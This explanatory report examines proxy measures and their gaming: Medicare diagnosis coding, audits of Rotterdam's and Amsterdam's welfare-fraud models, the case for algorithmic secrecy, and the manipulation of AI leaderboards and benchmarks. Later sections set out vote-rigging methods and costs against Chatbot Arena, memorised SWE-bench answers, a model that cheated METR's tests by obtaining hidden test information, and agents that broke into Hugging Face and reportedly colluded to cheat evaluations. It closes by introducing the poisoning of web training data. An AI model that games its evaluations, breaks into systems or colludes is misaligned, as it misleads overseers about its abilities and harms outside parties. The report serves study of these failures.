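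Goodhart's law partly describes Medicare, where basing payment on recorded diagnoses has weakened the link between those diagnoses and later spending but not destroyed it. MedPAC estimates that the scores are about 10% too high, which is expensive, but they still contain much information about who is ill. The law does not describe the hospital programme, because nobody was trying to raise or lower costs to influence which patients received a nurse.

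Fixing one of the two failures can also make the other worse. Obermeyer and colleagues improved the hospital's model by replacing cost with a count of chronic conditions, but such a count comes largely from diagnosis codes, which Medicare's insurers have learned to increase. Cost was a less valid proxy but harder to exploit, because raising it means spending money on care. If each place in the programme brought a doctor's practice $2,400 a year, the repaired model would give that practice a reason to search its charts for more conditions to code. An owner who replaces a proxy with a more accurate one therefore needs to check who can alter the new one and how much it would cost them.

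## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model: proxies, a leaked dataset and the case for secrecy

Medicare publishes how much each diagnosis is worth, and insurers act on that information. Authorities that search for welfare fraud have mostly kept their models secret, arguing that claimants would otherwise learn how to avoid a check. That argument can be tested in Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, because the city eventually gave journalists a working copy of its model. It also accidentally gave them the records of thousands of welfare recipients.

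### How the model ranked claimants

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. The city considered it unfeasible to check them all within a year or two, according to a minister's written answers to the Dutch lower house, *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2022). From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with help from the consulting firm Accenture to choose many of the people it investigated.

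According to the investigative journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, the model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, district, marital status and command of Dutch. Other inputs recorded appointments with the city or caseworkers' impressions of a person, including remarks on physical appearance. The model used these inputs to calculate a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked all recipients by score and referred the top tenth, 3,000 people, for investigation. They typically investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, partly because the same person might not face an investigation two years in a row.

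Sometimes investigators only checked bank statements or proof of address. In other cases they visited people's homes, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands, and some people lost their benefits entirely.

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a person's data, and the results determine a number. Training builds the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In the invented example below, four equally large groups of past cases differ in whether the person missed an appointment and whether they moved house in the past year. The first tree splits the cases only by the missed appointment and assigns each half its average share of fraud labels. The second tree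 uses the move to correct the first tree's results.

| Group | Share labelled fraud | First tree | Second tree | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment, moved | 90% | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.9 |
| Missed appointment, did not move | 50% | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Kept appointment, moved | 50% | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| Kept appointment, did not move | 10% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Rotterdam's model added up the outputs of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and rescaled the total to a score between 0 and 1. A question about one trait may come up only after a particular answer about another, so having children, for example, can raise one person's score and barely affect someone else's.

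### Labels from people already under investigation

The hospital programme used cost as a faulty label for illness. Rotterdam's label, which recorded whether an earlier investigation had ended in "fraud" or "no fraud", had two faults of its own.

The label counted unintended breaches as well as deliberate ones. The city told Lighthouse that recipients must report changes in their living situation or finances, and that it wanted to find these changes quickly so that nobody received too much or too little for long. The label suits that aim, but a model trained on it predicts irregular files, not dishonesty. If people who struggle with official Dutch make more mistakes on forms, the model can learn this pattern correctly and still lead the city to send a fraud investigator to somebody who needed help with the paperwork.

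The other fault was that labels existed only for people whom the city had investigated. Let *Y* be 1 if a person has broken a rule, *S* be 1 if the city has investigated him, and *x* be his inputs. The city wanted to know *P*(*Y* = 1 | *x*), the chance of a breach among everyone with those inputs. Its data could only show

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x, S = 1),$$

which is the chance among those it had already picked out. The two agree if the city investigates at random, but it also followed anonymous tips and ran themed investigations, such as one of all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood.

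A model can learn a false difference between groups if investigators selected people from each group in different ways. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. The city checks 100 men at random and finds 20 breaches, then checks 100 women who were reported in tips and finds 60. A model trained on these 200 files would rate women as three times as risky as men. Lighthouse raised the possibility of this bias in Rotterdam but could not establish which groups it had affected.

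The data showed clear signs of selection. About half the people in it were labelled as fraud cases, against 21% in the city's random sample. Under-27s made up nearly 7% of recipients, so a representative dataset would have included about 880 of them, but this one had 52. Even so, age was the most important input by far, and the model gave young people higher scores. The city retrained the model every year on data that included people the model had selected, so an early mistake could add more cases of the same kind to the data.

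### What the audit found

Lighthouse published its audit with the magazine WIRED in March 2023. To isolate the effect of a trait, the journalists made two copies of the training data. In one they turned everybody into a man and in the other everybody into a woman, leaving all else as it was, and ran both through the model. They then compared how many people in each copy scored above the cut-off for the top tenth. A model passes this test if

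$$P(d = 1 \mid G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 \mid G = 0, C = c),$$

where *d* = 1 means a high-risk score, *G* is the trait and *C* stands for the other characteristics. They repeated the tests on synthetic records that resembled the real ones, mostly with similar results.

Of the three traits that mattered most for discrimination, language made the largest difference. About 20 inputs concerned language, and people were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed the cut-off when all of these were set to poor Dutch as when all were set to good Dutch. When only sex was changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed it. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7 in the unaltered data, but by only 1.09 when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else. Most of parents' disadvantage therefore came from things that tend to accompany having children,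 such as having been in a relationship. The effects of different traits also added up, and a copy of the data in which everyone was a migrant mother produced more than five times as many high-risk scores as one in which everyone was a single Dutch man.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of checks that find a breach, the model would find about 32 breaches in 100 checks, compared with 21 at random, and the other 68 people would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a fair description of the curve as a whole, but it may slightly understate the model's accuracy at the top of the ranking, which is the part the city used.

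Lighthouse could not establish whether the higher scores were mistaken, because it did not have the fraud labels needed to compare how often men and women with the same score had broken a rule. If one group breaks the rules more often, an accurate model will flag it more often. Some of the altered profiles were also improbable, such as a 60-year-old with a small child. The tests covered only the version of the model from 2020 and 2021.

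Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed which inputs the model used four times before suspending it in 2021. The code included a script to test whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy was a proxy that could bias the results, and had found responsibility for the model badly organised. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) goes further and argues that anyone who had examined the list of inputs against the history of Dutch welfare policy could have seen the bias before the city used the model. The list does make the risk obvious, but only running the model could show that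 language mattered far more than sex.

### When a model uses a proxy for ethnicity

Ethnicity was not among the inputs, so any claim of ethnic discrimination rests on language being a proxy for it. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines such proxy use precisely. A program makes proxy use of a protected trait *Z* if an intermediate result *U* within the program, such as the answer to one question in a decision tree, is strongly associated with *Z* and also influences the final decision.

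They measure association with

$$d(U, Z) = 1 - \frac{H(U \mid Z) + H(Z \mid U)}{H(U, Z)}.$$

*H* is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. *H*(*U* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains about *U* when you know *Z*, and *H*(*U*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 1 if each variable completely determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

In an invented group of 100 people, half are from migrant families. Forty of those 50 have failed a language test, as have 10 of the other 50. Knowing either fact about a person leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the other, and the total uncertainty about both is 1.72 bits, so *d* = 1 − 1.44/1.72 = 0.16. Guessing a person's background from the test result would be right 80% of the time, so even a low *d* can matter.

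Influence is the chance that a decision changes when one random person's intermediate result is replaced with another's. In the same group, suppose the test result decides whether the model flags a person in 12 cases out of 100. A random swap changes the test result half the time, so the influence is 0.06. An analyst sets a minimum for each measure, and an intermediate result counts as proxy use if it reaches both.

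Datta and colleagues show why both are necessary with the example of a bank that sees postcodes but not race. If the bank lends in one mostly white district and one mostly black district, it relies on postcodes without relying on race. If it lends only in the white districts, it uses race by proxy. It can hide this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline, which removes the association between race and offers. An auditor would detect this by examining the code, but not by comparing outcomes.

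In Rotterdam, the altered copies of the data are good evidence of influence, though they compare two extremes rather than random swaps. The evidence for association is indirect. People with a non-Western migration background make up 51% of those on municipal benefits nationally, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. The city refused to give Lighthouse a breakdown of its own recipients by background, so outsiders could not calculate *d*.

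The definition also has a gap, because Datta and colleagues' detection method examines one expression at a time and, as they acknowledge, many different weak proxies may together have a strong influence. The Rotterdam model's language inputs, about 20 of them spread over 500 trees, could easily be such a case. Their companion paper, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues' *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), adds that the method relies on the owner to supply accurate information and not try to evade detection.

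Datta and colleagues leave it to human judgement whether a detected proxy use is wrong, since the law sometimes excuses a proxy that serves a legitimate need. Rotterdam might have claimed such a need, because Dutch law requires welfare recipients to reach a certain level of Dutch or risk losing benefits. Instead, the city conceded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, while pointing out that some people born in the Netherlands also read poorly.

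### The rows behind the charts

Rotterdam gave Lighthouse the source code, the list of inputs and eventually the model file, but refused to release the training data on privacy grounds. Instead, it sent an HTML web page with a bar chart for each input, showing how many people had each value. These counts should not have identified anyone.

A chart on a web page can be a finished image, or the browser can draw it from data included in the page. The journalists found real individual records in the source code that produced the charts in Rotterdam's file. The city said that this "should not have happened", reported it to its privacy officer and asked for the data to be deleted. Lighthouse moved the data to a secure location, restricted access and, after taking legal and privacy advice, decided to keep it for the analysis and delete it after publication.

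The asset to be protected was the welfare records of about 12,700 people, a number calculated from Lighthouse's figures on the under-27s. The rows left out names, telephone numbers and postcodes but included age, languages, children, money problems and days at the current address. A neighbour or former partner might recognise someone from such a combination.

The records crossed a trust boundary when the city released the file to an outside organisation. Somebody produced the charts and an official approved the release, but the welfare recipients, who had the most to lose, had no say. The official presumably looked at the charts, which were harmless. The rows of data were visible only when the file was opened as text, and the journalists found them by reading the source.

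The data leaked through a file of charts in the model's documentation, so a review of only the model's scores and code would have missed it. Nobody extracted the data from the trained model, as researchers have done with language models. Checking the file's size might have been enough to catch the leak, because charts for 315 inputs with 20 bars each need 6,300 numbers, while 12,700 rows of 315 values contain about four million. A safer process would count the people in each bar before making the file, so that the rows never enter it.

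The mistake also improved the audit. Feathers observed in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the journalists got the training data only by luck. The people whose records leaked belonged to the group the audit was meant to help, so the leak both breached their confidentiality and helped protect them.

### The argument for secrecy

Lighthouse sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries and obtained a model file only from Rotterdam. Authorities usually resisted by citing the risk of fraud or a supplier's proprietary technology, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The argument from fraud runs as follows:

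1. If an authority discloses its model, claimants will game it.
2. Gaming does serious harm.
3. Therefore the model must stay secret.

The Dutch state used this argument to defend Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), a national system that linked government files to find people at higher risk of benefit or tax fraud. In 2018 the responsible state secretary warned that offenders could adapt if the state revealed SyRI's risk models, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. Rotterdam did not rely on this argument when it withheld its data.

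Whether the first premise holds depends on the inputs. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) ask how closely a proxy is tied to what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can alter the proxy, and whether altering it leads to wrong decisions. A Rotterdam claimant could not change his age, the most important input, and could do little about his sex, his children or the length of his last relationship. He could learn Dutch and pass the test, but the law wants him to, so that would be improvement rather than gaming. Caseworkers wrote the comments about him, which leaves inputs such as how often he contacted the city or whether he admitted to having flatmates. A false answer about flatmates is itself a breach that an investigator can discover.

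In a hypothetical case, a man hides income and would lose €6,000 if an investigator opened his file. A change that lowers his chance of a check by five percentage points is worth 0.05 × 6,000 = €300 to him. He might write fewer e-mails for that sum, but he would be unlikely to move house. He also has only one file and little chance to experiment, unlike a Medicare insurer with many thousands of members. The label also covered people who break a rule without knowing it, and they have no reason to game the model.

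Cofone and Strandburg add that complex models are hard to game even after considerable disclosure. This is true for a claimant who has only a list of 315 inputs, but less so for one who has the model file and can test invented profiles, as the journalists did. Lighthouse and its partners also put a reconstruction of the scoring system online. This gave no one an advantage because Rotterdam had already stopped using the model, but the same page would have helped a fraudster in 2019. The first premise is therefore weak for a list of inputs and stronger for a working copy of a model in use.

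On the second premise, The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life. The state had put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at €500 million to €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute the figures. But these figures cover all fraud, and the case for secrecy depends on the additional fraud that disclosure would cause. By the estimate above, 1,000 checks in Rotterdam find about 315 breaches if the model chooses them and 210 if they are random. If gaming made the model useless, the city could return to random selection, which nobody can game, so the rough upper limit on the loss is 105 findings per 1,000 checks.

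Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also requires that gaming do more harm than secrecy. The SyRI case shows some of the harm from secrecy. The state told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and not a self-learning system, but withheld the risk model and its indicators because citizens "could then adjust their conduct accordingly". The court said it therefore could not check the state's description. It also noted that the law did not require the state to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. In February 2020 it held that the SyRI legislation lacked sufficient safeguards and violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations behind the case.

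Human Rights Watch (2020) concluded that the state had failed to persuade the court that it needed to hide how the model worked. The court accepted the purpose of the legislation but found its safeguards inadequate, so the ruling does not mean that a government must publish every model. The court also said that a law which interferes with private life must be clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. The state had objected to disclosure because people would adjust their conduct to the model. The two positions are compatible if a government publishes the duties of claimants and hides only how it selects files for checking, as tax offices do, but then someone outside the government must be able to examine the selection.

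Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. Feathers describes MiDAS, a system in Michigan that wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people and had an error rate of 93%. Ten years after its launch, the claimants' lawyers still did not fully know how it worked. In 2022 the Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer that when an algorithm leads an authority to investigate someone, the authority must tell them so during the investigation and explain how the algorithm works, so that they can dispute mistakes. An authority that follows this rule cannot keep its model wholly secret.

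Legal scholars disagree about how often gaming justifies secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg cite Bambauer and Zarsky's *The Algorithm Game* (2018) among the works that warn of people using disclosed rules to obtain benefits they do not deserve. They think the threat is exaggerated when it is used as a blanket objection, and they point out that an authority can often build a model that is harder to game instead of hiding the one it has. But they do not dismiss the danger altogether. One of their sources describes how the discussion site Reddit published most of its code but kept secret a part that protects its voting from automated accounts. Secrecy makes more sense there than for a claimant's age, because votes are easy to fake in large numbers.

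For a model like Rotterdam's, the gaming argument can justify withholding the model file and exact cut-offs from the public while the model is in use. It does not justify hiding the inputs, the meaning of the label, the accuracy or the results for different groups, or keeping the model from a court or an auditor. Van Schie and colleagues note that an alderman had set out the model's indicators in a public letter in 2021. The city accidentally released the welfare records, which needed much stronger protection than the model.

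### Amsterdam's more open attempt

Amsterdam, by contrast, complied at once when Lighthouse Reports asked in early 2023 for documents and code on a model the city was still developing. Lighthouse's 2025 account covers a system meant to reduce the number of welfare applicants investigated, find more incorrect applications within that smaller group, and avoid bias.

The model had 15 inputs, none of which stated sex or ethnicity, and was of a type designed to let people see how each input affects the score. It sent any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. As in Rotterdam, its labels came from past investigations and had the same weakness. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers using the old method had flagged only about 7% of recipients.

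Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam tested for bias before the model affected anybody. Experts re-examined recent applications that the model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The results depended on the measure, as these figures for the first version show:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
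| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is the product of the first and last rows, which for non-Dutch applicants is 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%. One way to lower it is to flag fewer people in that group. If the model then flags only the clearest cases, its flags for that group become more reliable, which widens the gap with Dutch applicants in the last row. A more accurate model can reduce several kinds of error at once, so Lighthouse goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed when the groups differ in how often an investigation is warranted. The gap in the last row did grow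 in Amsterdam, however.

The city corrected the bias by reweighting, or making some training cases count more than others. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label. On the test data, the two groups then had almost the same share of wrongly flagged people. However, the gap between full-time parents and others widened, which nobody had intended.

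From June to August 2023, the model screened all new applications in a live pilot. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged applicants with Dutch nationality more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. The city shelved the project in late November.

Lighthouse attributes the excess investigations to a cut-off that was too low, probably because over half the cases in the training data were suspect. Raising the cut-off would have been simple, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The model failed without anyone gaming it. A secret version would have failed in the same way, and fewer people could have found out.

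Amsterdam could not legally give Lighthouse individual records, so the two agreed on remote access, in which the journalists designed the tests and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals. The totals covered eight demographic divisions, the training, test and pilot data, and the model before and after reweighting. They also included the outcomes of investigations, so Lighthouse could calculate error rates for each group, which it had been unable to do in Rotterdam even with thousands of leaked rows.

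The arrangement was slow and required trust, since the city could have returned false numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. An audit office with its own access to the records could rerun some of the tests and find out why.

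## AI leaderboards and benchmarks: scores as stand-ins for ability

Lighthouse could test Amsterdam's welfare model because the city agreed to run the tests. Few people choosing a language model, a program that writes answers to questions and instructions, can arrange similar tests, so they rely on published scores. Some scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check for each answer. Others come from public votes, which a leaderboard turns into a ranking. Both kinds of score are proxies for how well a model does useful work. Developers who profit from a high score have several ways to raise it.

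### How anonymous votes become a ranking

The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, and the platform picks two models to answer it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote and hinders anyone who wants to vote for a favourite.

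Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank players in sports. In the form given by Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, a model with score *R<sub>i</sub>* beats one with score *R<sub>j</sub>* with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

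A model with 1,300 points should therefore beat one with 1,200 points in 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−0.25</sup>) = 64% of their contests. A lead of 17 points corresponds to only 52%. Arena's software fits all the scores to the votes together, so it can compare two models that have never been matched directly, as long as contests with other models link them.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), these rankings greatly influence the press, the AI industry and academic research. A developer with several candidate versions of a new model may also let Arena's voters decide which to release. Some of the companies Arena ranks have helped fund it, and *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's first full description, names Google among its supporters.

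### Voters who recognise the models

A voter who wants to favour one model must first know which answer came from that model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words in those answers. With well-chosen questions, the classifiers could tell most of the models from the rest with over 95% accuracy. Asking a model for its name often works too, but Arena discards votes if an answer reveals a model's name.

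The researchers then simulated dishonest voting on a copy of Arena's past votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first place took 3,127 false votes. Because that model appeared in few contests, the attacker had to ask about 206,000 questions, or 66 for each useful vote. Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. Models at the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer genuine votes, and one of them climbed four places with 381 false votes. Arena told the researchers that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking.

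Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = D + aN + b\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil,$$

where *D* is the one-off cost of building the classifier, *N* is the number of questions or votes, *a* is the cost of each one, *b* is the cost of an account and *m* is the number that each account may submit. The last fraction is rounded up to a whole number of accounts. They put the classifier at $440, which would be nearly the whole cost on a site with no defences. Suppose instead that the site requires a login, allows 100 questions per account, and that an account costs an invented $1. The 206,000 questions then require 2,060 accounts, and the attack costs $2,500. That is still very little for a company with a product to sell.

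Refusing repeated questions would raise the cost much further, to roughly $453,000, because the attacker would need a new question and a new classifier each time, at about $2.20 by the researchers' estimate. This defence does little against a developer promoting its own model, because the developer can hide a statistical watermark in the model's answers and recognise those answers without a classifier.

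Arena already had bot detection and rate limits on voting, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs when the study appeared. Huang and colleagues also tested a method that flags accounts whose votes differ from normal preferences. Attackers can evade it by voting in line with the public ranking in every contest that does not include the model they favour. If Arena published slightly altered scores, it could catch voters who copied them, but it would also misinform honest readers.

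Min and colleagues found a more efficient attack, which uses contests between other models. Suppose the model being promoted has often beaten model A. A false vote for A raises A's score, and the promoted model's past wins over A then count for more. In a simulation with 20,000 false votes, this approach raised a model by about ten places, compared with about four when the false votes were cast only in the model's own contests. A model could gain five places without appearing in any new contests. They report that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but most of the models they promoted were far from the top, where places may be easier to gain.

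They also tried discarding votes that contradicted a clear favourite. At the strictest setting, this reduced the gain from about ten places to six. But the filter also discards honest votes against the favourite, which are needed to correct a wrong score. As with the virtual cars on Waze, the more lasting defence is to make each additional false participant harder to create.

### The best of 27 variants

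A developer can benefit from chance by entering many versions of a model under made-up names and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues identified 27 such private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. A developer that uses this access to obtain a misleading score is a participant adversary, even when every vote is genuine.

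Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and have a true score of 1,400. Their measured scores will differ, because each rests on a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected value of the highest of *N* measured scores is

$$E[\max] = \mu + e_N\,\sigma,$$

where μ is the true score and *e<sub>N</sub>* is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. With measurement noise of 10 points, the best of the 27 will show about 1,420 points although none of them deserves more than 1,400. A rival that enters a single model with a true score of 1,410 will usually rank below it.

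To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the error margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, two identical models will differ by at least 17 points almost a quarter of the time. But a developer that publishes only the higher score exploits this noise.

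The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is what the formula gives for noise of 5 points. If the variants are equally good, a gain of 10 or 20 points is more plausible than one of 100.

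New votes also reduce the error. If a score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, the expected excess falls to 10 points after 2,000 new votes and to 2 points after 18,000. The ranking is therefore least reliable just after a release, when a developer would most like to advertise it.

Variants usually differ in quality too. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which benefits everyone. This is a good argument as long as voters prefer more useful answers. But voters can also respond to style, and Arena has introduced rankings that adjust for answer length.

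The Llama 4 model ranked on Arena was not the one that people could download. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta had tested 27 variants and publicly listed one, which placed second. Meta had tuned that version for conversation. Singh and colleagues pointed out that Arena did not guarantee that the listed and public versions were the same, so a buyer could choose a model based on another model's score.

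Singh, Nan and some of their co-authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began to investigate after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than models from its commercial rivals. They described private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately. It added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

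Private tests also give a developer data, in the form of the questions people ask its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Much of that disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to 38.6%.

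To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena questions and answers. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, but helped little on other tasks, which suggests gaming rather than general improvement. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment does not show how much of a difference human voters would have noticed.

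Singh and colleagues asked Arena to forbid developers from withdrawing scores and to set a public limit on each developer's private variants, perhaps three at a time. They also asked for fairer sampling, equal treatment when Arena retires models, and a full list of retired models. They had found 205 models that had almost disappeared from contests, while Arena listed only 47 as retired.

Arena has adopted part of this. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena lists retired models publicly and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw them, with no fixed limit.

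### When the checking code is wrong

When a benchmark uses automatic checks instead of human votes, models can't raise their scores by imitating or pleasing voters, but the scores depend on the quality of the checks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and the program's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fixed program passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published this selection in 2024 after engineers removed tasks they considered unfair.

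OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the task description. In one task, the tests required a specific function name that was not in the instructions, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

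A model could pass such a test by remembering the original repair, which was on the public web. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own GPT-5.2, could reproduce original repairs or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. For one of these, its written reasoning included the software version in which the programmers had added the feature the tests required.

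The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without prior knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Further gains could therefore have reflected better memory of public code. This can happen without an attacker, since developers train on large collections of code that include the answers. A dishonest developer could also include the answers deliberately, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

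OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing its 731 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at least about ten points of the top score must have come from broken tasks.

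The direction of the error matters for security. An overly strict test rejects good work and makes a model look weaker than it is, while a test that checks too little accepts an incomplete repair, so a model can raise its score without doing the task. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, or about 69, while the automated review gave 4.1%. Both errors can do harm because OpenAI uses such results when deciding whether to release models and what safeguards they need. If a test understates a dangerous ability, the company may apply too few safeguards.

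### When the model cheats

The model under test can also exploit the checks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tests are more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

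In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some cases the model had obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

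| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these three figures is a safe measure of ability, and METR called none of them robust. The first counts cheating as failure, although the model might have succeeded honestly, and it is too high if METR missed other cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. The highest figure credits the model with work it did not do and lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests.

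METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research work. It based this partly on the general trend and partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, whose model it was evaluating. OpenAI also had a contractual right to review the report before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

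In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, attributes the attack mainly to an effort to understand the evaluation's scorer.

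## Training data taken from the web: expired domains, editable pages and planted documents

Language models had memorised SWE-bench answers from public web pages, which developers collect in bulk as training data. Nobody had planted those answers to influence a model, but a person who publishes or alters a page that ends up in the training data may be able to poison the model. Unlike a false traffic jam on Waze, the resulting fault can last until the developer retrains the model.

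### Why a list of addresses is not a fixed dataset

Models that relate pictures to words learn from captioned images, and the largest datasets contain billions of them. Software collects these by scanning web pages and recording each image's address and caption. The dataset's maintainer usually publishes only the list of addresses and captions, because the images would take too much storage and might raise copyright or privacy problems. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries, and its images would fill several hundred terabytes. To train on it, a developer runs a program that downloads whatever image is at each address that day. Website owners can change their images at any time, so two developers using the same list may train on different pictures.

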